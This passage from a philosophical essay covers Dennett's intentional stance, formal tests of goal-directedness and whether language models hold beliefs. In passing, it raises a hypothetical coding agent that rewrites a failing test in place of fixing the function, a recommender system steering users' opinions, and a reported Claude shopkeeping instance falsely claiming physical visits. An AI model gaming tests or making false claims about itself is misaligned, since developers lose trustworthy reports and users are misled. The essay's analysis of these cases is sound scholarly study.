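Suppose Jones bets on the dots using the simple rule and allows for 25 per cent errors. Brown has found some order among those errors, so his rule is more complicated but wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Listing Brown's errors takes about 260 bits and listing Jones's takes about 730, so Brown's complete description is shorter if his rule takes less than about 470 bits more to state than Jones's. Both descriptions can be well under 900 bits, and if they are, both patterns are real. Brown may claim that his is *more* real, but Jones can answer that his rule is so quick to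 use that he places more bets and makes just as much money.

Dennett believed the same thing could happen with beliefs. In his example, Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella, and their accounts agree about most of what she believes and wants. They sometimes make different predictions, perhaps about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, or even whether she will take her own life. Each is right in some of these cases, and neither can find anything in his failures that would help him improve his account. Dennett concluded that there may be no deeper fact about which account describes her real beliefs.

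The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations with the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thought this made the problem look too easy, because the two scales never lead to different predictions about whether water will freeze. But he gave no actual case of two interpretations that remain equally good permanently. In *True Believers* he had called radically different interpretations of a human being practically negligible, and cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking, in which two unrelated solutions become less likely as the coded text gets longer. The possibility of a permanent tie is therefore no reason to stop collecting evidence when two interpretations conflict. It does mean that someone can believe in real patterns without believing that there is a single correct list of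 anybody's beliefs.

Later philosophers have used real patterns well beyond psychology, to explain how the ordinary objects and higher-level sciences we talk about relate to physics. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, asks how people come to find such patterns at all. He points out that there is no general way to compute the length of the shortest possible description. An observer can therefore prove that a pattern exists by producing a shorter description, but his failure to find one proves very little. Gładziejewski replaces the shortest possible description with a quantity that one can calculate for a given set of candidate models:

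total description length = length of the model + length of the data given the model.

Gładziejewski illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110. The model "repeat 01 eight times" is 2 bits long but gets 10 digits wrong, for a total of 12. "Repeat 01101111 twice" is 8 bits long and gets 2 digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16 bits. The second model has the lowest total of the three, though repeating the first eight digits exactly would take only 8 bits and make no errors. For simplicity, Gładziejewski counts one bit per wrong digit. This is too few, because a receiver also has to learn which digits are wrong. At one bit per error, the image with 10 per cent noise would need 90 bits for its errors instead of 420.

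This formula picks whichever of Brown's and Jones's descriptions takes fewer bits in total, counting the bits needed to state Brown's complicated rule. It ignores how long a prediction takes to work out and how much harm a wrong one does, so it may not settle their argument. Gładziejewski accepts that the shortest description may not be the best one for an agent with particular aims and limits. He mainly proposes that the brain learns by something like this process, keeping its model of the world simple while reducing the errors in its predictions. If so, people find patterns in one another in the same way that their brains find patterns in all sensory data. That would explain how we come to attribute beliefs, but it would not show that everything we attribute them to has them.

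### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine in 1981 that seems to pass Dennett's test without having a mind. Its makers have stored a sensible reply to everything anyone could say to it in a conversation of fixed length, say an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversation so far in an enormous table and prints the stored reply. Block's argument assumes that such a machine is possible, that its replies would be as sensible as an intelligent person's, and that looking up replies in a table takes no intelligence. It follows that sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence, and presumably not for belief.

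The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. If the questioner chose from only ten remarks at each turn, a conversation of eighty turns would need 10⁸⁰ entries for the last turn alone, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett discussed this kind of combinatorial explosion in *True Believers*, though he did not mention Block there. He wrote that adding ten per cent to what a system must handle tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. Brains are finite and fast, so they must represent the world in a compact way that extends to new cases. Language models are also compact in this sense. Gładziejewski describes one as a heavily compressed version of its training text.

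Block can grant all of this, because his first premise requires only that the machine be conceivable. Dennett claimed that predictability is *all there is* to being a believer, and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute that claim. Dennett could insist that the machine has beliefs for an hour, but this is hard to accept when its makers did the thinking behind every reply before the conversation began. He could also object that the machine has no senses, so its states have as little connection with the world as a thermostat's, but Block could then enlarge the table to cover camera images. Dennett would do better to weaken his thesis to a claim about machines that someone could actually build: if the stance predicts such a machine well across many new situations, that is strong evidence that the machine has the kind of internal organisation believers have.

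### Intrinsic and as-if intentionality

John Searle's objection rests on a distinction between intrinsic intentionality, which a thirsty person has, and as-if intentionality, which we attribute to a dry lawn when we call it thirsty. The person wants water whether or not anybody says so, while the lawn wants nothing, even if calling it thirsty helps a gardener. Searle argued that because the intentional stance can give good predictions in both cases, good predictions can't be what makes a desire real.

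Dennett argued that nothing has intrinsic intentionality. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) retells his example of the "two-bitser", a vending machine that accepts American quarters. The machine also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas, which we call a mistake while it is in the United States. If someone moves it to Panama, where its new owners want it to take quarter-balboas, accepting a quarter becomes the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so whether its internal state means "quarter" or "balboa" depends on what its owners use it for. Dennett thought that what our own states are about similarly depends on what evolution selected them to do.

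Searle could accept everything in the story about the vending machine, since he never thought that vending machines had intrinsic intentionality. The argument depends on the further claim that people are in the same position, and Jonathan Bennett, who was broadly on Dennett's side, thought the example gave that claim little support. The owners' wishes concern what the machine is for now, whereas natural selection concerns where an animal came from. The machine also does nothing to get coins into itself, so it doesn't have even a rudimentary goal. And it is so simple that it matters little whether we can call any of its states an error.

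Bennett argued that an observer can identify a more complicated creature's errors without knowing anything about evolution. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and also at bits of bark that the wind blows past. We could say that it wants flies and sometimes mistakes bark for one, or that it wants any small dark object and never makes a mistake. The first description is better if the animal also catches flies in several other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark.

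Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, answered that he had deliberately picked a very simple machine so that nobody would think there was a deep fact about which coins it wrongly accepts. He challenged those who believe in deeper facts about people to say what about the more complicated cases introduces them. Bennett's animal doesn't meet that challenge, and he didn't intend it to. Bennett's evidence about flies and bark consists of relations between the animal and its surroundings, so it doesn't support Searle, though it does show that Dennett didn't need to bring in natural selection. Searle is left with the conviction that a thirsty person differs from a lawn in more than complexity. Many people share it, probably because people *feel* thirst. But that is a reason to think the stance leaves out consciousness, and someone could accept this while agreeing with Dennett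 about belief.

### When belief explains more than a mechanism

Bennett thought that Dennett had created a problem for himself by counting thermostats as having beliefs, and proposed a condition that would exclude them. Under this condition, we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so unifies cases that no single mechanism unifies. Suppose a sea animal waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. We could say that it wants food and thinks food is near, but a single link between stimulus and movement already explains every case. Another animal finds food sometimes by smell and sometimes by sound, and gets it by running, swimming or climbing. The triggers and movements differ between these episodes, but each time there was something the animal could do to get food, and it did it.

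Animals make mistakes, so Bennett refined this. On each occasion, the surroundings must at least seem to the animal's senses like ones where it could get food, and it must move in a way that would probably have worked there. He used the same method to decide *what* an animal believes. If a monkey gives a cry and its companions climb trees, the monkey may want them to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them in the trees. To attribute the more complicated desire, we need a variety of cases in which the companions respond to the news of a leopard in different ways, some not involving trees.

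Dennett doubted that this would produce a sharp line. Theorists may disagree about whether a term names a unifying concept or is just a grand name for a list of separate reflexes. Even human engineers range from the habit-bound to the brilliant, and he saw no point on that scale at which an approximate intentional system becomes a genuine one. He thought a perfectly rational agent is an ideal, like a frictionless bearing, that real systems approximate to varying degrees.

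Bennett and Dennett were closer than this exchange suggests. Bennett also said that his condition was a matter of degree, adding only that some things don't meet it at all. And the criterion in *Real Patterns* already achieves much of what he wanted. For the sea animal, "when it detects the chemical, it waves its tentacles" is about as short as a description can get, so mentioning beliefs doesn't shorten it. For the hunting animal, a list of triggers and movements grows with every new method of finding food, while "it goes after food" stays the same length. Bennett's version is more useful in practice because it gives an observer something to look for. To find out whether a system has a goal, we should vary the clues and block the usual route, then see whether it reaches the same result another way.

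Varying the conditions also raises the question of why an animal's past success in getting food by running, swimming and climbing should lead us to expect it to dig for food. Bennett gave two possible reasons. Evolution may have preserved many separate mechanisms because each helped to get food, or the animal may be able to learn which movements bring food. In either case, it would be more than a coincidence that the mechanisms all serve one end.

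### Whether attribution presupposes rationality

The last objection concerns Dennett's instruction to attribute the beliefs an agent *ought* to have. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore took his view that belief involves an "element of interpretation" to rest on this instruction, and tried to show that we can do without the instruction. Dennett had argued that natural selection favours creatures with mostly true beliefs. They replied that if this is so, it is a plain fact about our history and leaves nothing to interpretation, since a creature can't benefit from beliefs it doesn't really have.

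They also considered the possibility that beliefs are mostly true by definition. In that case, suppose that people have "shmeliefs", which work exactly as beliefs do but could, in some possible world, be mostly false. Shmeliefs would still be about things and would still guide action, so the definition of "belief" can't show that every state of this general kind must be mostly true.

In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) answered the point about evolution with the example of a sailboat. Someone who regards centres of gravity as abstractions might say that, strictly speaking, no boat has one. By Fodor and Lepore's reasoning, a low centre of gravity then couldn't keep a boat upright. Dennett blamed this absurd conclusion on the demand that we call such things either fully real or non-existent. His reply answers the claim that his view makes beliefs useless, but not the argument about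 shmeliefs. To answer that, he needs to show that we can't identify any state of this kind without assuming that its owner is largely rational.

Fodor and Lepore thought that we can plainly predict what people will think and do without assuming that they are rational. The moon looks larger near the horizon, and we can predict that a stranger will see it that way without knowing whether any reasoning lies behind the illusion. A chess player who always falls for knight forks will probably fall for the next one. We expect the newspaper boy to bring tomorrow's paper because he reliably does what he intends, without asking whether delivering papers is a rational choice for him. In each case, they said, a regularity connects one mental state with another or with an action, and it supports the prediction whether or not it is rational. Belief attributions would be of some use even if people drew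 an obvious conclusion from their beliefs only 87 per cent of the time.

Dennett asked how anyone would arrive at that 87 per cent. One way might be a true-or-false questionnaire of 999 pages, on which people who tick "true" for *p* and for "if *p* then *q*" then tick "false" for *q* 13 per cent of the time. We would suspect that they had misread the questions, and if they persisted after we had explained, that would be the best possible evidence that they had not understood them. Finding the sentences written in their brains wouldn't help, because we would first have to translate the brain's language, and we could do that only by assuming that its sentences fit together sensibly. We also couldn't put a single belief into an otherwise empty head, since someone who says "snow is white" but can't tell snow from bubble gum does not believe that snow is white.

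I think Dennett is right that we have to assume someone is rational to find out what they believe. Even with the moon illusion, we know how the moon looks to other people mostly because they tell us, and we take their words to mean what a sensible speaker would mean by them. Fodor and Lepore are right that we can sometimes do without the assumption afterwards. Once we know that a chess player is trying to win, we can use his past blunders to predict the next one without assuming he is rational, although we needed that assumption to tell his blunders from his sacrifices.

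## Formal tests for goals and agency

An observer has to judge how well a supposed goal fits all of a chess player's moves, including the bad ones, to tell his blunders from his sacrifices. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have tried to define a good fit precisely, and some have proposed ways to calculate it.

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) lists conditions for a good interpretation of a machine. McCarthy called it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. For example, when it got too hot upstairs in his house, he wondered which thermostat had a false belief about the temperature. Neither did; a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck.

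McCarthy wrote B(*s*, *p*) for the statement that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. Among his conditions for a good B are that:

- the beliefs include the obvious consequences of other beliefs and are as consistent as possible;
- they change in reasonable ways, for example because of what the machine observes;
- the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals;
- it believes what it asserts, unless it has a goal that involves lying;
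- no B with fewer beliefs accounts for the same behaviour.

Under the last condition, a stone has no beliefs and a simple thermostat has only three possible ones: that the room is too hot, too cold or all right. McCarthy added that the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on. When several sets of beliefs meet the conditions about equally well, he credited the machine only with the beliefs they share. In Dennett's story of Ella, those would be the many beliefs that Brown and Jones both attribute to her.

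In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), Allen Newell based prediction on a principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. He treated knowledge and goals as a level of description above the program, just as the program is a level above the circuits. Neither McCarthy nor Newell assigned numerical scores to interpretations, so an observer can't use their accounts to work out how much evidence six good moves provide.

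### Weighing an agent against a device

Suppose a mouse in a corridor takes six steps, all of them towards some cheese. If the mouse is after the cheese, it steps towards it with probability 0.9, which allows for mistakes. If it moves at random, the probability is 0.5. An observer who initially gives the cheese-seeking hypothesis a probability of 0.1 can update it by Bayes' rule:

P(seeker | six steps) = (0.1 × 0.9⁶) / (0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.5⁶) ≈ 0.79.

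Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, built a fuller version of this calculation. They describe a device by a rule that takes what the system has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. They describe an agent by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it, and assume that the agent mostly chooses the actions that maximise it. Starting from even odds,

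P(agent | behaviour) = M(agents) / (M(agents) + M(devices)),

where each M is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over all the agents or all the devices under consideration. Even odds would raise the mouse's 0.79 to 0.97.

In the test case, an experimenter moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any one of the balloons. A device could respond only to its own last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which made 24 combinations. The device calculation updated its probabilities after each move. When a combination first occurred, each of the four directions had a probability of 1/4. If the triangle then went left, the probability of left rose to 2/5 for the next time that combination occurred.

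The table gives a score for each explanation, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the explanation assigns to the path. Lower scores are better.

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 |
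| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The gap of 6.85 in the top row means that the path is about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The test also classified the triangle as an agent on its wasteful trip to the blue balloon, because random or reactive movement would rarely reach the balloon. It classified the triangle as a device when the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall.

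For the random walk, the probability of a device was 0.92, but this means only that the device explanation was slightly less bad than the agent one. Giving every direction a probability of 1/4 would have produced a log loss of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is lower than that of either explanation.

Comparing hypotheses in this way can't distinguish between two that make the same predictions. Suppose the cheese was always to the mouse's left, and the observer adds a third hypothesis that the mouse is a device that steps left with probability 0.9, wherever the cheese is.

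| Hypothesis | At the start | After six steps left | After the cheese moves to the right and the mouse steps right once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks cheese | 0.100 | 0.447 | 0.805 |
| Steps left | 0.100 | 0.447 | 0.089 |
| Moves at random | 0.800 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

After a thousand more steps to the left, the first two hypotheses would still be equally well supported, but a single step after somebody moves the cheese favors one over the other by nine to one. To tell them apart, the observer has to move the cheese or wait for it to move by itself.

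### Changing what actions do

If the observer moves the cheese to the right and the mouse follows, the mouse may want the cheese, or it may have a simpler reflex to step towards the smell. To distinguish the two, the observer can change what a step does.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

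They also use a mouse as an example. It starts in the middle of three squares and steps left or right on ice. With probability *p* = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. So

P(cheese | step right) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.70,

and the mouse should step right. If someone changes the ice so that *p* is 0.25, the same formula gives 0.30, and the mouse should step left and slide into the cheese. A mouse that wants cheese will learn to do this after enough trials. A mouse with only the reflex will go on stepping towards the smell.

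The method can also separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenters give the mouse cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that varies one feature of a system at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which choices change.

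The same idea applies to the coding agent with the failing test. The developer could make the test report success whatever the function returns, and tell the agent so. An agent whose only goal is a passing test then has no reason to edit the function, while one whose goal is to fix the bug still does.

On this definition a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. After training, the policy usually stays fixed, and only retraining would adapt it if its actions began to have different effects. Simple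 agents therefore get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

Kenton and colleagues also used the method to question an earlier safety proposal for content-recommendation systems. The proposal would reward the system for clicks that a model of the user predicts, not for actual clicks, so that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers commonly build such a model from records of how past users responded. If recommendations affected people's opinions differently, those records would differ, which would change the predictions and the policy the system learns. By the test of adaptation, such a system may still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

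Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm works, but their proof relies on strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to change each part of the system and let the agents learn of the change. The algorithm can also fail to tell agents apart, treating a robot and a human as a single agent when they share exactly the same utility function.

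### Scoring how well a goal fits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, returned to Dennett's criterion of predictive success and replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. "Maximum entropy" means "as random as possible". For each level of success an agent could have, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, this policy is

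π(action) = exp(β × U(action)) / Σ exp(β × U(alternative)),

where U is the expected utility of an action and the sum covers every alternative. The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. With *n* alternatives, the score is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π(action) − log(1/*n*)],

where the average covers the actions the agent actually takes. For a series of decisions, they add up these terms, and U takes account of what the agent is likely to do later.

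In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting value of β is log 2, which predicts this 80 per cent exactly. The average log probability is then −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

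The score measures evidence for a goal-seeking policy over a random one. Six perfect choices, each scoring about 0.69 (ln 2), add up to about 4.16, which corresponds to odds of 64 to 1. Larger problems allow higher scores because the agent has more opportunities to show what it is doing. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can put a minus sign on such scores.

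When the goal is unknown, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. The versions for known and unknown goals were both tested on CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent must cross from the top left corner to the top right without stepping on the cliff between them, while a wind sometimes blows it upwards. In one experiment, the agent followed the best possible policy for a goal region of one to four squares.

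| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true goal | Score for the best goal the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score for the true goal falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies would do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to achieve it. The score does fall from one square to three, but it rises slightly at four, which doesn't fit this conclusion. In the one-square case, the search probably missed the best answer, since the true goal scores higher than anything it found. They warn that the search can stop early, so it gives only a lower limit on the best score.

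Another experiment made the agent act at random some of the time. At the lowest setting, 10 per cent, the true goal scored 2.4, while the best goal the search found scored 26.1. An observer who accepted the highest-scoring goal would have attributed to the agent a goal it had not been given. The formula treats serious mistakes as less likely than minor ones, but this agent was as likely to take a random step beside the cliff as anywhere else. That probably explains why its true goal was such a poor predictor of its behaviour.

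### Every behaviour maximises something

We can always invent a utility function that a system's behaviour maximises. For example, if we assign 1 to a lectern standing still and 0 to anything else it might do, a lectern that stands still gets the highest possible utility. Saying only that a system maximises some utility function therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues accept that if the utility function may refer to the agent's own actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score. They say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would therefore not be very informative. They instead let utility depend only on results, such as where the mouse ends up. This works well when many different actions lead to the same result, but less well on a grid, where each step leads to a different square, so rating squares can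 be nearly the same as rating steps.

Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing complex utility functions. A utility function that takes ℓ bits to write down can start with a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ). One that lists every action the system took is about as long as that list, so it gains nothing, for the same reason that calling an image "F" did not compress it. In their experiment, they simply limited the goals to four.

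The adaptation test deals with the invented goal more directly. If the lectern's only goal were to stand still, it would do so whatever the effects, so it would never adapt to a change in them and would not count as an agent. The objection therefore defeats a careless definition of agency but none of these three methods. They avoid it only because someone has decided which goals, results or changes to consider.

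### The observer's choices

Whether agents are allowed to change goals can reverse the test's result. In the table of paths, the triangle that headed for the magenta balloon and then the green one scores 30.30 as an agent and 64.49 as a device, where a lower score means a better fit. The agent score allows for a change of goal along the way. If agents must keep one goal throughout, that score rises to 92.14 and the same path looks more like a device's.

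The devices were also at a disadvantage because they could see only the cell in front of them, while Orseau and colleagues worked out the agents' best moves from a map of the whole grid. A device that could read its own position might have a table listing the right move for every square. The longer table would count against it, but some of the evidence for agency would disappear.

Orseau and colleagues discuss a deeper version of this problem. Suppose the observer allows every possible program as a device and gives shorter ones more weight. One of these programs takes any goal and works out how to pursue it. Any agent can then also be described as a device by including that program, which adds a fixed length to the description. This extra length soon stops mattering as goals get more complicated. They suggest penalising devices for slow computation as well, but this could make everything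 look like an agent, so they also propose penalising complicated goals more heavily.

Kenton and colleagues face the same difficulty over what to include in the model. If the experimenter leaves out what an agent really wants, the method labels the nearest cause of it as the agent's goal. MacDermott and colleagues add that the result depends on which variables the experimenter marks as adjustable rules and which as ordinary events. The mouse in their example counts as an agent in one diagram but not in another, although the causal structure is essentially the same.

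Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and argue that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their examples are weak, because MEG correctly gives zero for them. In one, a mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese, so every path is equally good and wandering looks like optimal cheese-seeking. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The mouse's choices make no difference to the result in either case, so every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy that achieves this utility is random movement, so no behaviour can count as evidence of a goal.

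Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger point when they ask how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. In CliffWorld, for example, when the goal region has four squares, the agent's true goal scores 18.9, but the search found a goal that scores 35.4. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the agent heads for the nearest squares in the region, so a narrower goal that rewards only those squares predicts its actions better.

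Their other main example has two mice in the same grid. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be reasoning about it in the same way. Rajcic and Søgaard show that the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical obstacle for agents that deal with people or with one another. But it does not show that the mice have no goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard say themselves that failing to measure something is not evidence of its absence.

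These scores are relative to a set of hypotheses, but calling them "in the eye of the beholder" goes too far, because anyone who uses the same four balloons and the same devices will get 30.30 and 64.49. Observers can also compare sets of hypotheses by using each to predict paths they haven't seen. A set that allows for changes of goal will predict better if the triangle keeps changing goals. Dennett claimed this kind of objectivity for real patterns, and it allows two good descriptions to do equally well.

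Tom Everitt, who worked on both *Discovering Agents* and *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, has since proposed, with colleagues, a way to distinguish lack of effort from lack of ability. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the experimenters use controlled tasks to measure an agent's abilities, work out the best it could achieve with them, and compare this with what it actually does. This avoids treating an agent as indifferent to the goal when it does badly because the task is beyond its abilities.

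### Goals in new conditions

Even with a good set of hypotheses, a high score describes behaviour only in the conditions that produced it. A device that always steps left gets a perfect cheese-seeking score if the cheese is always on the left. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this in their mouse example by putting the cheese on either side with equal probability. Their mouse could still fail the ice test, which their example doesn't include. They also point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores, because one different step at the start can take the agents to parts of the grid where they face different choices.

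MEG also cannot always distinguish a goal from the means of reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when an agent can affect a result only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for a goal concerning the step as for a goal concerning the result. If a mouse can get cheese only by reaching a certain square, the score can't show that it wants the cheese rather than the square. To find out, the experimenter has to move the cheese off the square, as in the test of adaptation. That test covers only the changes that the experimenter thinks of making.

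Another approach is to look for the goal inside the system. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed programs from their internal states, using example programs that had learned from either sparse or frequent rewards. MacDermott and colleagues thought methods of this kind might eventually be more reliable in new conditions, though in 2024 they considered behavioural tests more practical. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that a classifier does not settle how finely to describe the goal.

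In CliffWorld, which goal predicts the agent's behavior depends on whether its policy is fixed or can be worked out again. Suppose somebody builds a wall around the nearest squares of the four-square goal region. If the policy is a fixed list with one move for each square of the grid, the agent will keep pushing against the wall, as the narrow goal of reaching the nearest squares predicts. If the experimenters then work out a new policy for the same reward, the agent will head for the remaining goal squares, as predicted by the wide goal of reaching any square in the region.

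## Whether language models have beliefs and goals

A language model resembles the agent with a fixed list of moves in that its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, usually stay the same after training. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that anyone who can't change a belief in response to strong evidence doesn't really have it, which seems to rule out beliefs in such a system. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that the model can still learn from the text in its prompt. If a user corrects a mistake, later answers in the same conversation can reflect the correction. The model loses the correction when the conversation ends, but people also forget things they have learned.

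Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, sets consciousness aside and sorts positions by their answers to two questions: whether language models have any mental states, and whether people should describe them as if they did. One camp answers no to both. Another says models have no mental states but people should describe them as if they did, because it regards the model as playing roles. Shevlin is drawn to a third position, that models may have beliefs, desires and intentions in a limited sense, and perhaps no other mental states.

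### "Just" predicting the next word

People who deny that language models have beliefs or goals often begin with how the models work. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Critics such as Gary Marcus and Michael Wooldridge have concluded that the models are autocomplete, or impressive statistics, and that nothing in them thinks.

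Shevlin answers with a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. We can describe an information-processing system by the task it performs, the procedure it uses, or the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A complete description of one kind doesn't make the others false. If it did, a complete neuroscience would show that people have no beliefs either.

He thinks the critics are right about some mental states, though. Some people report that they have no mental images, yet they can still judge whether one drawn object is a rotated copy of another. We say they do this without imagery, because "mental image" refers partly to a particular mechanism. Pain is probably similar, so the details of how a model is built could show that it feels none. "Belief" depends much less on mechanism, so it is harder to rule out on those grounds.

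Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans objected to the question in 2025 because they regard large models as a cultural and social technology, like writing or print, that gives people access to what others have recorded. On this view, asking what a model believes is a category mistake, like asking what a library believes. A library can hold books that contradict each other without having an opinion. But a social technology can still have goals. A tax office is a social technology too, and we can predict much of what it does by supposing that it wants to collect the tax it is owed and believes that some people have underpaid.

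Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that counts against another implication of the library comparison, that a model only retrieves what people have already written. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board, and it learned to output mostly legal moves. They then trained probes, separate classifiers that receive only the model's internal activity, to guess whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The model did equally well when the researchers excluded from its training every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so that it had no record of those games to retrieve.

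Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. But representing something is different from having goals about it, and they leave open whether the models act in the organised way that beliefs and desires require.

### Attribution by default

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin et al. (2025) put the burden of proof on the sceptic. If we had exchanged letters with someone for years, we would think they had a mind without meeting them. By the same standard, the paper argues, we should attribute beliefs and desires to a system that converses coherently unless we find a specific reason not to. It advises being more cautious about attributing consciousness.

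We have reason to discount at least some of what a model says about itself. Its developers trained it on human writing, which is full of people describing their thoughts and feelings, so we should expect it to produce such descriptions whether or not they are true. Shevlin gives the example of a version of the model Claude that its developer, Anthropic, put in charge of a vending business in its offices. It claimed to have visited an address in person and announced that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody could use that announcement to predict a delivery, but someone might still predict the model's orders from what it thought was in stock.

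List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, accepts Dennett's method but not his definition. If treating a system as an agent explains its behaviour well, List takes this as evidence that the system is one, just as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that there is gravity. He compares this evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. On this view, the conversation of Block's lookup machine can be misleading evidence of agency.

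In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) keeps the definition and applies it to ChatGPT. When he asked about the novelist Honoré de Balzac, ChatGPT told him that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a reader who wanted to see where he married should go there. Anyone who had attributed the belief about Berdychiv to the model could have predicted the general content of these answers. In another trial it named Paris instead, but Frankish still thought that attributing beliefs predicted its answers well enough to credit it with millions of them.

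Frankish proposed that a language model has only one desire, which is to play what he called the chat game. The player has to give replies that count as cooperative in human conversation, and users can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for answers in verse. Frankish followed Dennett's procedure of attributing the desires a system ought to have, given its needs, and he could find no need that a language model would satisfy by informing or comforting anyone.

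For a coding agent, this single desire predicts too little. An agent told to make a failing test pass could be playing the game whether it repairs the function or rewrites the test. To predict which it will do, the developer has to specify what the agent counts as a cooperative reply, which means attributing a more specific goal to it. Frankish, writing about chatbots in 2024, treated people differently because their words are connected to much of their nonverbal behaviour. An agent that edits files and runs programs has at least some behaviour of this kind, so by his reasoning we may be justified in attributing more desires to it.

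### Playing a character

Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommended in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. We can then say that the character is jealous or wants to help, as we would of a character in a play, without believing that anything is really jealous. Shevlin reports that they avoided strong claims about what lies behind the role. He constructs a bolder position, in which there are only roles and the model itself has no mental states.

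The idea of role play explains the blazer and tie well. Shopkeepers in stories wear clothes, and a model continuing a story about a shopkeeper may mention them. But when an actor plays an angry man, the actor's intention to seem angry explains his behavior. If the model has no intentions, something else must explain why its characters are so predictable.

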